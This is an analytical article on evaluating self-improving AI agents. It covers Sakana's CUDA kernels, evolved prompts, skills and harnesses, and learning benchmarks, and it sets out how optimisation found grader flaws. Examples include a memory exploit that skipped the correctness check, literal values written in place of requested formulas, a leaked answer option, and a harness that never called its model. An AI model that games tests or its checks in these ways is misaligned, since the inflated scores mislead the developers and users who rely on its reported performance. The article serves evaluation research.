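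## Large gains that came from flaws in the test

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that a search by language models had found programs that ran up to 100 times faster. Some of these speedups came from a flaw in the code that checked the results. Chance can add several points to a score, but it can't produce an apparent speedup that large.

### GPU programs that passed without doing the work

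Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer used language models to write kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip (GPU), such as multiplying two matrices. The models translated operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. They then repeatedly rewrote the kernels to make them faster. The harness checked each kernel's output and timed it.

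Sakana's announcement, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 401*, described kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's own, but those were the extreme cases. Sakana reported that the system sped up 186 of 250 operations, with a median speedup of 1.52 times.

Sakana also released the kernels, so outsiders could test them. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one X user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, posted that the original code contained a subtle mistake. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana then admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologized and said the system could find other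 exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

The tasks came from KernelBench, a benchmark maintained by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab. The lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how an exploit of this kind can work. The test computes the correct answer with PyTorch and leaves it in the chip's memory. A kernel that does nothing then receives the same memory for its output. The checker finds the correct answer there and passes the kernel, which has taken almost no time. *KernelBench v0.1* also lists kernels that call PyTorch's functions instead of doing the calculation themselves.

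A simple calculation can expose an empty kernel. A chip that reads 2,000 gigabytes per second needs at least 2 milliseconds to read 4 gigabytes of input. If a kernel that must read all of that input finishes in 0.1 milliseconds, it can't have done the work. Timing it again would not reveal the problem, because the kernel would be just as fast.

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later said that the system had "cheated" and that the speedup in preliminary results was closer to 10% to 100% (1.1 to 2 times as fast), according to a Nikkei Asia report summarized in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated" to speed up training*. Sakana also built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests speed and correctness under more varied conditions. Sakana's paper *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* says existing kernel benchmarks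 have exploitable loopholes and too little variety in their tests.

### One sentence in place of a whole search

Flaws in a test can also produce large gains for agents that evolve prompts and skills. Zeng and colleagues had found that noise often hides small improvements, so they asked how some studies could report gains of 10 to 40 points. They audited the largest gains on 12 benchmarks with three models, using prompts and skills released with GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite and artifacts from their own runs.

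The researchers first tested whether a single instruction could explain each gain. A language model flagged candidate instructions in the evolved text, and they checked these by hand. They wrote the most likely one as a short rule, usually one sentence, and added it to the starting prompt without changing anything else. They did not revise a rule after seeing its results. Across the 27 pairs of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, the rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

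On SpreadsheetBench, the rule was to "write computed literal values into the answer cells, never Excel formula strings". An Excel file can store a formula together with its last calculated result. A Python program that writes a new formula usually stores no result, because Excel calculates it later. The grader released with the method read the stored results without recalculating, so it treated a formula with no stored result as an empty cell.

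Suppose the agent from the earlier example writes a correct formula for the March total. The user opens the file in Excel and sees the right number, but this grader marks the task as failed. If the agent writes the number instead of a formula, the grader marks the task as passed.

Zeng and colleagues then repaired the evaluations and rescored the same artifacts. For SpreadsheetBench, they recalculated each workbook before grading it, as the benchmark's official evaluation does. On the eight benchmarks they repaired, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

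The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's percentage scores on six of them. DocVQA has questions about images of documents, and LiveMathematicianBench has multiple-choice questions based on recent mathematics papers.

| Benchmark | Original grader: start | Original: evolved | Original: start plus one rule | Repaired: start | Repaired: evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 35.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 69.4 | 75.3 |
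| AIME 2025 | 11.5 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 80.3 | 82.8 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 37.0 | 73.8 | 46.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| OfficeQA | 35.5 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| DocVQA | 73.1 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| HotPotQA | 51.2 | 57.9 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 89.2 |

In the most striking row, AIME, the model was already solving about 80% of the problems but scored only 11.5% because the original grader accepted only a bare integer. A developer who saw the score rise to 51% might conclude that the agent had become much better at mathematics, when it had mostly changed how it wrote its answers.

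### A leaked answer

The flaw in LiveMathematicianBench was in the questions. Each has five options and asks for the strongest statement that can be proved. In 85 of the 177 released questions, one of the options is that another is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and that option is always the correct answer.

One answer option appears in 46 of the 106 test questions and is correct every time, so an agent that always picks it gets those 46 right without reading any mathematics. Testing on new questions doesn't expose this shortcut, because the new questions have the same flaw. The researchers therefore rescored the agents on the 60 test questions without the option, and none of the evolved skills helped on those.

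The short rule worked poorly on this benchmark because the models often ignored it. When the option was correct, GPT-5.4 nano chose it 4% of the time with the rule and 67% of the time with the evolved skill. The search had found both a shortcut and an effective way to get the model to take it. The skill gave a reason for choosing the option, listed the ways it may be worded, and repeated the advice just before the final answer.

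### Gains that survived the audit

A gain can be real even if a one-sentence rule reproduces it. PUPA tests whether an agent can get help from an outside model without revealing a user's private details. The rule of replacing those details with general descriptions recovered roughly the whole gain of 10 to 18 points on this benchmark. The researchers found no flaw in the grader, and the rule describes what a user would want. The 90% figure therefore shows how simple most gains were, and the repaired scores are better evidence of whether they were real.

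The fall to 0.8 points excludes PUPA and the three other benchmarks without a known flaw. One of them is HoVer, where the agent has to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. Better search strategies produced gains of 8 to 13 points on HoVer. A single rule recovered less than half of that gain for two of the three models.

On HotPotQA, gains of 5.5 to 7.6 points remained after the grader was repaired. When Zeng and colleagues reran GEPA with the repaired grader, the agent found about 10 percentage points more of the articles it needed, which is good evidence that its searches improved.

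Some evolved harnesses also produced large, real gains of 16 to 32 points on ALFWorld with two of the models. The starting agent kept only the last two steps of its history in the prompt, and in one run, changing that setting alone raised the score by 29 points. The agent became more useful, but the gain was so large partly because the starting harness had an obvious handicap.

The repairs also have weaknesses. For HotPotQA, DocVQA and SearchQA (trivia questions with search results), the repaired grader accepts an answer if it matches exactly or if two language models both judge it correct. Lenient judges would raise the starting scores, as one did with the essay scores, and make the evolved prompts look less useful. Lenient judging can't explain the results on SpreadsheetBench, AIME or LiveMathematicianBench, where the repairs did not depend on a judge's opinion.

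A benchmark with a repaired grader can still measure the wrong ability. On SearchQA, removing all the search results barely changed the scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89.4% with them and 90.2% without them, so the benchmark was testing what the model already knew instead of its ability to use search results.

### Why the search finds the flaw so reliably

Greedy selection is unreliable for small improvements but works well for large ones, and a flaw in the grader can produce a very large gain in score. On SpreadsheetBench, avoiding formulas was worth about 30 points under the original grader. This strategy emerged in all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano that the researchers examined.

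Avoiding formulas still raised the score by about 6 points under the repaired grader, because the program that recalculates the workbooks doesn't support every Excel function. With 39 validation tasks, 6 points is two or three tasks, a difference that noise can easily hide. Half of the 12 artifacts from new runs advised the agent to avoid formulas, but only two made it do so.

A noisy selector therefore tends to favor changes that exploit flaws in the test over real improvements. It may discard a useful change worth two points while keeping a change that exploits a mistake on half of the tasks. Repeating the search would make the result look more trustworthy, since every run would find the same large gain.

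### Spreadsheet skills that worked on new workbooks

In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly more favorable conclusion about the same benchmark. They studied how an agent's skill document changes over ten rounds, using GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro on five benchmarks. In separate runs, the model revising the skill read records of both successes and failures, only failures, or only successes.

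Only 55 of the 388 candidate revisions set a new best score on the validation tasks. Some of those gains were probably luck, since one unchanged skill scored from 71.4% to 83.7% when the researchers evaluated it eight times on 49 tasks. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, selecting by validation score yielded an evolved skill that also improved the test score.

The largest gains were on SpreadsheetBench, and the researchers checked them in several ways. They changed file names, added irrelevant requests and altered the required form of the agent's code. They also tried the skills on new workbooks. In cell-level tasks, the agent had to fill in or change particular cells, while sheet-level tasks involved changes to a whole sheet. These are the gains in percentage points:

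| Model | Test tasks | Altered versions of tasks | New workbooks, cell-level | New workbooks, sheet-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +35.6 | +35.5 | +53.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +37.7 | +43.8 | +50.3 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +28.8 | +32.3 | +31.0 | +11.1 |

These gains are too large and consistent to be chance, and the agents can't have memorized the answers for workbooks they had never worked on. Extra attempts don't explain the gains either, because GPT-5.5 solved 85.8% of the test tasks in one attempt with the evolved skill, but only 54.8% with the original skill, even when given four attempts at each.

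However, none of these checks used a grader that recalculates formulas. Liu and colleagues used the same 400-task version of SpreadsheetBench as Zeng and colleagues, split into the same numbers of training, validation and test tasks. Their grader also treated uncalculated formulas as empty cells, so it was probably the same grader or a close copy.

The skills contain the matching rule. Gemini's version includes an instruction to write calculated values even when the user asks for a formula, on the grounds that formulas will fail the evaluation. When that rule first appeared, Gemini's validation score rose from 38.5% to 69.2%, which was 31 of the 44 points it eventually gained on those tasks. The same revision also advised against unnecessary use of a particular Python library, so the rule about formulas may not account for the whole increase.

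Failed attempts were the best source for learning this rule, because their feedback showed that the grader had found an empty cell instead of the expected number. Skills written only from successful attempts changed the test scores by −2.5, +8.2 and −0.7 points.

The results on new workbooks also fit this explanation. In the failures the researchers describe, agents often wrote formulas in cell-level tasks. The evolved skills helped most on those tasks, while two of the three models gained almost nothing on sheet-level tasks.

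Liu and colleagues also rescored 100 answers with a second grader and found exactly the same gain, 32 points. But the second grader, like the first, read the stored values without recalculating them, so it could catch other grading errors but not this one.

The two studies therefore don't conflict, because a rule about formatting can transfer to every new task that uses the same grader. Liu and colleagues have good evidence that their skills lastingly changed how the agents worked, but not that the agents became 30 points better at editing spreadsheets. The skills also contained advice that could help a real user, such as how to handle duplicate column names and delete rows safely. Recalculating the saved workbooks and grading them again would show how much that advice contributed.

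The same caution applies to their results on LiveMathematicianBench. DeepSeek's evolved skill includes the advice that most questions have a hidden option about a stronger result, and that this option is often correct. The skill raised the test score by 10.4 points and the score on new papers by 33.3 points, but the second gain was measured on only six questions.

### When the format is part of the job

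Learning a format is a real improvement if the user needs that format. If an accounting program accepts only a bare number, an agent that returns "The total is 42,000 dollars" has failed, even if the total is right. A note to return only the number makes the agent more useful in that case, but not much more useful to a person who can read either answer.

Whether an agent should put formulas or fixed values in a spreadsheet depends on how the file will be used. A program that reads cells without recalculating needs values. But someone who asks for a formula usually wants the total to update when the data change, which a fixed value won't do. In that case, the rule that raised the score makes the agent worse at the job.

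Sometimes all an agent learns from feedback is an instruction that the researchers left out. OfficeQA's official prompt tells the agent to answer with a bare value, but the version released with SkillOpt-Lite omitted it. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 21.1 points after evolution, but the gain disappeared when Zeng and colleagues restored the official instruction and scoring.

Format rules can also reduce accuracy. On SearchQA, the rule to give only the shortest possible answer, without explanations in parentheses, raised GPT-5.4 nano's score by 8.9 points under exact matching but lowered it by 2.0 points when answers were graded by meaning. The model sometimes kept the wrong part when it shortened an answer such as "George Calvert (the 1st Lord Baltimore)".

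Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, distinguish three reasons why an agent may fail: it lacks the knowledge, it runs out of space to answer, or it misunderstands the required format or instructions. They argue that a better prompt can fix only the third. In one test that limited the model's output to 150 tokens, none of the six prompting methods they compared could overcome the limit.

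Yang and Li also tried to separate useful instructions from advice that merely satisfies a grader. GEPA had rewritten GPT-6's prompt for a financial analysis task, and the score rose from 0.704 to 0.844. One section of the new prompt repeated the grader's own criteria, including two templates for the summary and a warning that violations would fail. The model that wrote the prompt had inferred these criteria from feedback on failed answers. When Yang and Li removed the section, the score fell to 0.809.

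They attribute the lost 0.035 points to gaming the grader and the remaining 0.105 to better instructions, such as clearer accounting terms and a clearer order of calculation. If they are right, three-quarters of the gain was useful. But the evaluation had only 20 examples, and the paper also gives a different score for the evolved prompt, 0.891, without explaining why.

The division is also uncertain, because other parts of the prompt could have helped satisfy the grader's preferences too, and a company might want its summaries in one of the two templates. To find out how much of the gain matters to users, the researchers would need to have accountants compare the analyses, or check the figures with a grader that doesn't require the templates.

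### Results that anyone can check

Outsiders can fully check some results without relying on the grader that guided the search. In Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve*, for example, language models rewrite programs to raise a score. One of the resulting programs found a record solution to the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

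Checking a solution takes only the coordinates and radii. A circle with center (x, y) and radius r fits inside a unit square if x and y are both between r and 1 − r. Two circles don't overlap if the distance between their centers is at least the sum of their radii. With 26 circles, there are 325 pairs to check.

Even here, a careless test can have a flaw. Computers round numbers, so a checker may tolerate tiny overlaps, and a search can exploit that tolerance to get slightly larger circles. If no overlap between circles or with the border exceeds ε, shrinking every radius by ε makes the arrangement valid and lowers the sum of the 26 radii by 26ε. With a tolerance of one millionth, the sum falls by 0.000026, so a result that beats the previous record by more than that is still a record after the correction.

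AlphaEvolve, a similar system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, produced a result that needs no such allowance. The problem was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. The arrangement is a list of points with whole-number coordinates. It is valid if no two points are closer together than the distance from the center to the farthest point. Any two points are then at least 60 degrees apart as seen from the center, which is enough to keep the spheres from overlapping. A computer can check all 175,528 pairs exactly.

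A GPU kernel is harder to verify than the 593 spheres because it has to work on every possible input, and a test usually covers only some of them. The spheres are a single finite object, so the check can be complete.

Exact checking also prevents noise from inflating a best-so-far curve. Rechecking a valid arrangement of 593 spheres will always give 593, even if a program found it by luck.

The proof shows that the arrangement exists, but not that the system learned from feedback. Showing that it learned would require comparing its programs with the same number written without any information about earlier scores.

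## Evolved harnesses: comparison with extra attempts and unseen tasks

Evolving a harness uses many attempts, so Wang and colleagues asked whether it helps more than using the same number of attempts without evolving the harness. They gave four methods the same number of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of the 89-task benchmark with 28 faulty tasks repaired. They then tested whether an evolved harness also helped on tasks that weren't used to evolve it.

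### Four ways to use five attempts

All four methods start with the same minimal harness, which gives the model one tool for running shell commands and no memory or skills.

- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts at each task. Without tests, the model picks the attempt it considers best.
- **Sequential refinement** makes five attempts in a row, and the agent reads a summary of the previous attempt before each new one. Without tests, the last attempt counts.
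- **Harness evolution** uses one harness for all the tasks. After each round, another copy of the model reads summaries of the attempts and rewrites the harness. Without tests, the last harness counts.
- **Harness scaling** also rewrites the harness after each attempt, but separately for each task. Without tests, the last attempt counts.

When tests are available, the last three methods also receive the pass or fail results of earlier attempts. The tests also determine the final result, which is the harness with the highest pass rate for harness evolution and any attempt that passed for the other methods.

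The researchers evolved harnesses with a published method called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE). They switched off its search for existing harnesses elsewhere, so any gain had to come from feedback. The budget counts attempts but not the work of rewriting the harness, which slightly favors the two methods that rewrite it.

### Results without tests

These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

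| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
| Parallel sampling | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| Harness evolution | 71.4 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 67.4 |
| Harness scaling | 76.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

Zeng and colleagues' estimate of evaluation noise on Terminal-Bench, scaled to this number of attempts, suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points for the difference between two averages in the last column. Parallel sampling's 4.9-point lead over harness evolution is therefore probably real. The 0.8-point drop from the starting harness to the evolved one could easily be chance, as could the gap between parallel sampling and harness scaling.

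GPT-5.4's score dropped by 5.6 points, and Wang and colleagues conclude from this that rewriting a harness without reliable feedback can harm a strong model. That is plausible, but the drop is weak evidence for it because the noise in such a difference is about 3.5 points for a single model.

The comparison also leaves out the main attraction of an evolved harness, which is that a developer runs the search only once. Five rounds on 89 tasks take 445 attempts. If the harness is then used on 10,000 later tasks with one attempt each, the search adds less than 5% to the number of attempts, whereas parallel sampling takes five attempts on every task. A harness that gained only two points could still be the better choice if the gain carried over to those later tasks.

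### When the tests choose the answer

With tests, the reported first-attempt success rate (pass@1), averaged over the three models, was 67.6% for the starting harness, 82.0% for parallel sampling and 69.7% for harness evolution. A lead of 12 points looks decisive, but the two methods' figures measure different things. The results for the two larger models show why:

| Method | Opus 4.6, reported pass@1 | Opus 4.6, solved within five | GPT-5.4, reported pass@1 | GPT-5.4, solved within five |
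|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.9 | – | 75.9 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 84.8 | 84.8 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| Sequential refinement | 83.1 | 90.4 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| Harness evolution | 73.0 | 83.2 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Harness scaling | 83.1 | 89.9 | 82.0 | 88.8 |

Parallel sampling uses the tests to pick a successful attempt whenever there is one, so the two figures are identical and its reported pass@1 is really a pass@5, like Reflexion's cumulative scores. With the unchanged starting harness, Opus still solves only about 70% of the tasks on its first attempt.

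The share of tasks solved within five attempts is the fairer comparison. On that measure, harness evolution and parallel sampling essentially tied, averaging 86.2% and 86.0% for the two larger models. Sequential refinement did better, at 91.8%. If a test suite is available and failed attempts do no harm, these results favor showing the agent its last failure over rewriting the harness for every task at once.

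The evolved harness's first-attempt rate is more meaningful because it comes from one attempt per task. It was only 2.1 points higher than the starting harness's. Even that gain may be partly luck, since the researchers selected the harness by its score on the same tasks.

Doubling the budget to ten attempts changed little for Opus. With tests, the evolved harness's first-attempt rate rose from 73.0% to 73.6%. The agent solved 86.5% of tasks within ten attempts during harness evolution, 88.7% with parallel sampling and 94.4% with harness scaling. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), by contrast, the harnesses evolved by Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 kept improving when the search grew from 10 rounds in 24 hours to 20 rounds in 48. That experiment compares shorter searches with longer ones, so it does not show whether using the extra hours for plain attempts would have achieved more.

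### What 34 unseen tasks can show

To test for reusable improvements, Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 of the benchmark's tasks, chose a version using 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The three models' average score on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the harness was evolved. Opus gained 1.2 points and GPT-5.4's score did not change, which implies a loss of about one point for GPT-5.4 mini.

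This test makes a large general improvement unlikely, but it would usually miss a gain of 3 or 4 points. Two runs on 34 tasks give 68 attempts per model. With the same noise estimate as above, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 5.6 points for one model and 3.2 for the average of three. The 95% interval around the average result of zero runs from about −6 to +6 points. A true average gain would have to be about 9 points to reach statistical significance 80% of the time, and larger if separate searches produce harnesses of different quality.

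Wang and colleagues interpret the result as severe overfitting to the training tasks. But overfitting would mean a large gain on those tasks that disappears on others, and the first-attempt gain in the main experiment was only about 2 points. A simpler reading is that the search found little that helped on either set.

The content of the edits is better evidence of memorization, particularly in harness scaling. For a task about counting the tokens in a dataset, the rewritten prompt contained the dataset's configuration and column names and the correct way to count. For a task that required building a compiler, it included the exact version of another program to install. These notes turned failures into passes on both tasks, but they can't help with a different one. Harness evolution produced more general rules, such as backing up fragile files before changing them, but a capable model may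 already do this without being reminded.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent memorization in *HarnessCompass* by rejecting any edit that mentions a particular task or depends on words found only in certain tasks. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, their method raised GPT-5.4's score from 54% to 66% in five rounds, and they report that the harness also helped on held-out tasks and with other models. The method also edits instructions separately from code and collects the agent's complaints about its harness, so the ban on task-specific edits may not explain the gains.

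### Separating extra computation from shortcuts

An evolved harness can also contain extra attempts. If its code asks the model for five answers and takes a vote, a single "attempt" with the new harness costs as much as five with the old one. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, therefore compare four versions of an agent on the tasks used for the search:

- the starting harness, with score S₀;
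- the starting harness with as much computation as the evolved one uses, with score S₁;
- the evolved harness with its known shortcuts removed, with score S₂;
- the full evolved harness, with score S₃.

The total gain is then the sum of three parts:

S₃ − S₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₃ − S₂) + (S₂ − S₁)

The gain has three parts: the gain from extra computation, the gain from shortcuts that fit only the benchmark, and the remainder. A language model searches the harness for shortcuts, and a person reviews its proposals. In the 21 settings with a significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%.

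The most extreme harness came from ALFWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote it for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, and the agent's success rate on the search tasks rose to 100%. Its 503 lines of code contained a list of 47 household objects and their usual locations, along with fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning. The program plays ALFWorld well, but it never calls the Qwen model, so its score doesn't measure what an agent built on that model can do.

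Testing on held-out tasks did not reveal the problem. Evolved ALFWorld harnesses scored almost perfectly even on kinds of chores and rooms excluded from the search, probably because Opus had already learned about the benchmark in training. On the mathematics benchmark with the leaked answer option, one evolved agent correctly answered all 53 test questions that included that option, but only 22 of the 71 without it.

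A large remainder does not prove a general improvement either. On SWE-bench, two Qwen models gained 8.3 and 12.5 points on the search tasks, and Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts or extra computation behind either gain. Yet both agents did worse than the starting agent on held-out tasks. The remainder can include unnoticed shortcuts, and probably also lucky scores.

### Games that reward a better harness

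Wang and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench was a poor place to look for benefits. Models already solve most of its tasks with a shell and a short prompt, and many of the remaining failures may come from the model's reasoning, which no harness can fix. They therefore used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, and levels of the same game share rules.

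The score rewards efficiency. If first-time human players typically need h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the level scores (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25% for that level. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more.

The agents played through VISTA, a harness that Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, designed for such games. It stores an image of every past state, lets the model zoom in on any of them and gives exact pixel values on request. Wang and colleagues ran it with its note files disabled, with the notes restored, and in a version where the agent could also write its own tools, skills and automatic rules. They also tested the ordinary coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The table shows the average number of levels completed per game, out of 7.3:

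| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex, fixed | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| VISTA without notes, fixed | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| VISTA with notes | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| VISTA with notes, tools, skills and rules | 6.2 | 4.8 |

Opus's efficiency score rose from 43.3 with a fixed harness to 77.5 with the fully editable one, and Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. These gains are far larger than any on Terminal-Bench and are consistent across games. Compared with the fixed version of VISTA, Opus completed more levels in 15 games and fewer in one, and Terra completed more in 14 and fewer in two. If the editable harness made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time for either model.

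One game, in which the player has to match small symbols that may be rotated or mirrored, shows how the gain came about. With notes alone, Terra misread the size of the symbols, tried one combination after another, and had finished one of six levels after 1,415 actions. With the editable harness, it wrote a short program that extracted each symbol from the pixels and compared all eight rotations and reflections. It finished the whole game in 256 actions, compared with 414 for people. In another game, Opus wrote a program that searched for the shortest solution and finished the last level in 20 actions instead of 133.

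The agent wrote these programs in response to what it saw and reused them on later moves and levels, which is good evidence of learning within a game. But the fixed version of VISTA gives the agent no way to run code, so part of the gain may come from having a programming tool rather than from keeping and improving programs. A fixed harness that let the agent run temporary programs and deleted them after each use would separate these two effects. The score also counts only moves in the game, so an agent can run a long search in its own code without affecting its score. Both agents had the same limit of 2,000 moves, but not the same amount of computation.

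Games may favor an editable harness for several reasons. Their rules are unfamiliar, so the agent discovers information the model doesn't have. Each move gives immediate feedback, and a tool written on the first level can be useful on the sixth. Terminal-Bench tasks, by contrast, have little in common, so a fix for one rarely helps with the next.

The harness also strongly affects scores in these games. When Han and colleagues added VISTA's human-designed tools for image memory and pixel reading to a simpler harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 70.1 to 99.0. An evolved harness has little room to raise stronger models' scores here, since Claude Opus 5 scores 100 with the standard version of VISTA. Han and colleagues caution that both models came out after the public games, which may have been in their training data.

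The results on games and on Terminal-Bench are consistent. On games, Wang and colleagues tested only harness scaling, which adapts to one game, and compared it only with sequential refinement. Harness scaling also did fairly well on Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, they found no evidence that a harness evolved on some tasks helps with others, and they did not test for this kind of transfer on games.

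### The best score on the same game

Wang and colleagues also used five tasks from EdgeBench, a benchmark that tracks improvement over long runs. In these tasks, the agent spends 12 hours writing and improving a program that plays a game. In one condition the harness stayed fixed. In the other, a copy of the model revised it after every three submissions or two hours, and the time this took counted toward the 12 hours. Each figure is the best score reached, out of 100:

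| Game | Opus 4.8, fixed | Opus 4.8, revised | GPT-5.4, fixed | GPT-5.4, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup | 17.1 | 22.4 | 9.9 | 13.3 |
| NetHack | 44.3 | 61.3 | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| OpenRCT2 (theme parks) | 38.4 | 47.8 | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| OpenTTD (transport) | 53.5 | 56.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| Battle for Wesnoth | 88.0 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 86.0 |

The revised harness did better in seven of the ten comparisons. Its advantage averaged 6.5 points for Opus and 3.8 for GPT-5.4, and its largest gains were much bigger than its losses. The results are encouraging but less conclusive than those on ARC-AGI-3, because each condition had two runs.

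The scores are also best-so-far scores, taken every half hour and whenever the agent submits its program. Luck raises the scores in both conditions, but it could raise them more for the revised harness if the agent using it submitted more versions or if those versions varied more in quality. Rerunning each agent's best program on new random maps would remove the luck.

Even then, the score would come from the game the agent had spent 12 hours adapting to. That score is the right measure for someone who wants a good NetHack program. To find out whether the revised harness made the agent better at writing game-playing programs, researchers would have to run the agent on a new game with each harness, revised and original, for the same number of hours.

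### Do successive optimizations add up?

A company that optimizes its agent once will probably optimize it again when new kinds of failure appear. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested whether a second round of optimization builds on the first. They compared GEPA, Meta-Harness and RELAI-VCL, a method from their own company, RELAI. All three started from the same GPT-5.5 agent and had 200 attempts per round.

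The first round used 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, the version before the repairs. The researchers then added ten more hard tasks and scored the agents on all 22, before and after a second round of optimization on the full set. The agents made two attempts at each task, so the percentages correspond to small counts:

| Agent | 12 tasks, after round one | 22 tasks, before round two | 22 tasks, after round two | Average of the three |
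|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimized | 15 of 24 | 25 of 44 | 25 of 44 | 58.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 16 of 24 | 30 of 44 | 26 of 44 | 64.6% |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 24 of 44 | 32 of 44 | 66.0% |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 32 of 44 | 34 of 44 | 76.4% |

RELAI-VCL led at every stage. It finished nine successes ahead of the original agent, which is probably more than chance, but only two ahead of GEPA. The researchers describe GEPA's first-round changes as harmful on the larger set, but the result there differed from the original agent's by only one attempt.

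The middle column mixes old and new tasks. Subtracting the first-round successes leaves the successes on the ten unseen tasks: 10 in 20 attempts for the original agent, 7 for GEPA, 13 for RELAI-VCL and 14 for Meta-Harness. Meta-Harness did best on these tasks, by one attempt. This is not visible in the "lifelong average" in the last column because the original 12 tasks count in all three of its parts.

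An avoidable mistake also lowered Meta-Harness's average. Every harness it produced in the second round scored worse than the one it already had, yet one of them became the final agent. Keeping the earlier harness would have raised its average to 67.7%, ahead of GEPA.

The optimizers' changes support part of the researchers' account. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 195 and included lessons labeled with the names of individual tasks. The other two methods made general changes, such as handling malformed commands better. RELAI-VCL also added a step that looks for test files and checks the work against them before finishing. This is sensible for a programmer with a test suite, but it wouldn't help where there are no tests to find.

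Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi attribute the success of their method, RELAI-VCL, to a rule that rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. The rule is a reasonable safeguard, but its effect is uncertain because RELAI-VCL could also change more parts of the agent than its two competitors, and each method was run only once. Running RELAI-VCL several times without the rule would show how much the rule contributes.

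## Benchmarks that try to measure learning itself

Most of the studies so far tested a particular method, such as a way of writing notes or choosing prompts. Since late 2025, researchers have also built benchmarks meant to measure learning itself. A performance test can't do this, because the highest-scoring agent isn't always the one that learns most. An agent that goes from 60% to 65% outscores one that goes from 20% to 50%, although the second improved far more.

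To test learning, researchers therefore have to measure the agent before it has any experience, then control how much experience it gets and what feedback comes with it. During the measurement, they have to freeze the artifact and use tasks that the agent hasn't practiced. They also need a control agent that attempts the same tasks without the experience.

### Board games with an inherited library

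Singh and colleagues meet most of these conditions in *Agent Plasticity*. Only a library of tools, strategies and notes carries over from one game to the next, and the model revises this library after each round of training games. The researchers call the resulting series of libraries a lineage.

In the main chess test, the agent plays three sets of games against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable skill, before the first revision and after each of 20 rounds. The sets are training games against levels 1 to 8, 12 held-out games against levels 3 to 8, and 12 harder games against level 12. When the model revises its library, it sees only the training games and a stronger engine's assessment of its moves.

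These are some of the largest gains in held-out games against opponents of ordinary strength. Each score is the percentage of games won, counting a draw as half a win. The later chess scores are averages over the last five rounds.

| Game and model | Score without a library | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Claude Fable 5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |
| Chess, Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 66.4 |
| Chess, GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0 | 36.9 |
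| Go on a 5×5 board, Claude Fable 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Hex on a 6×6 board, GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 77.5 |

Other models gained little from the same opportunities. Several stayed near their starting level in chess, and a few got worse. Claude Opus 4.8 improved substantially at Hex but got worse at Go.

Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent, but some were large. Fable 5 went from no wins in 12 games to six wins against the stronger Go program. Sol's score rose from 28.1% to 78.1% against the stronger Hex program, a larger gain than against the weaker ones.

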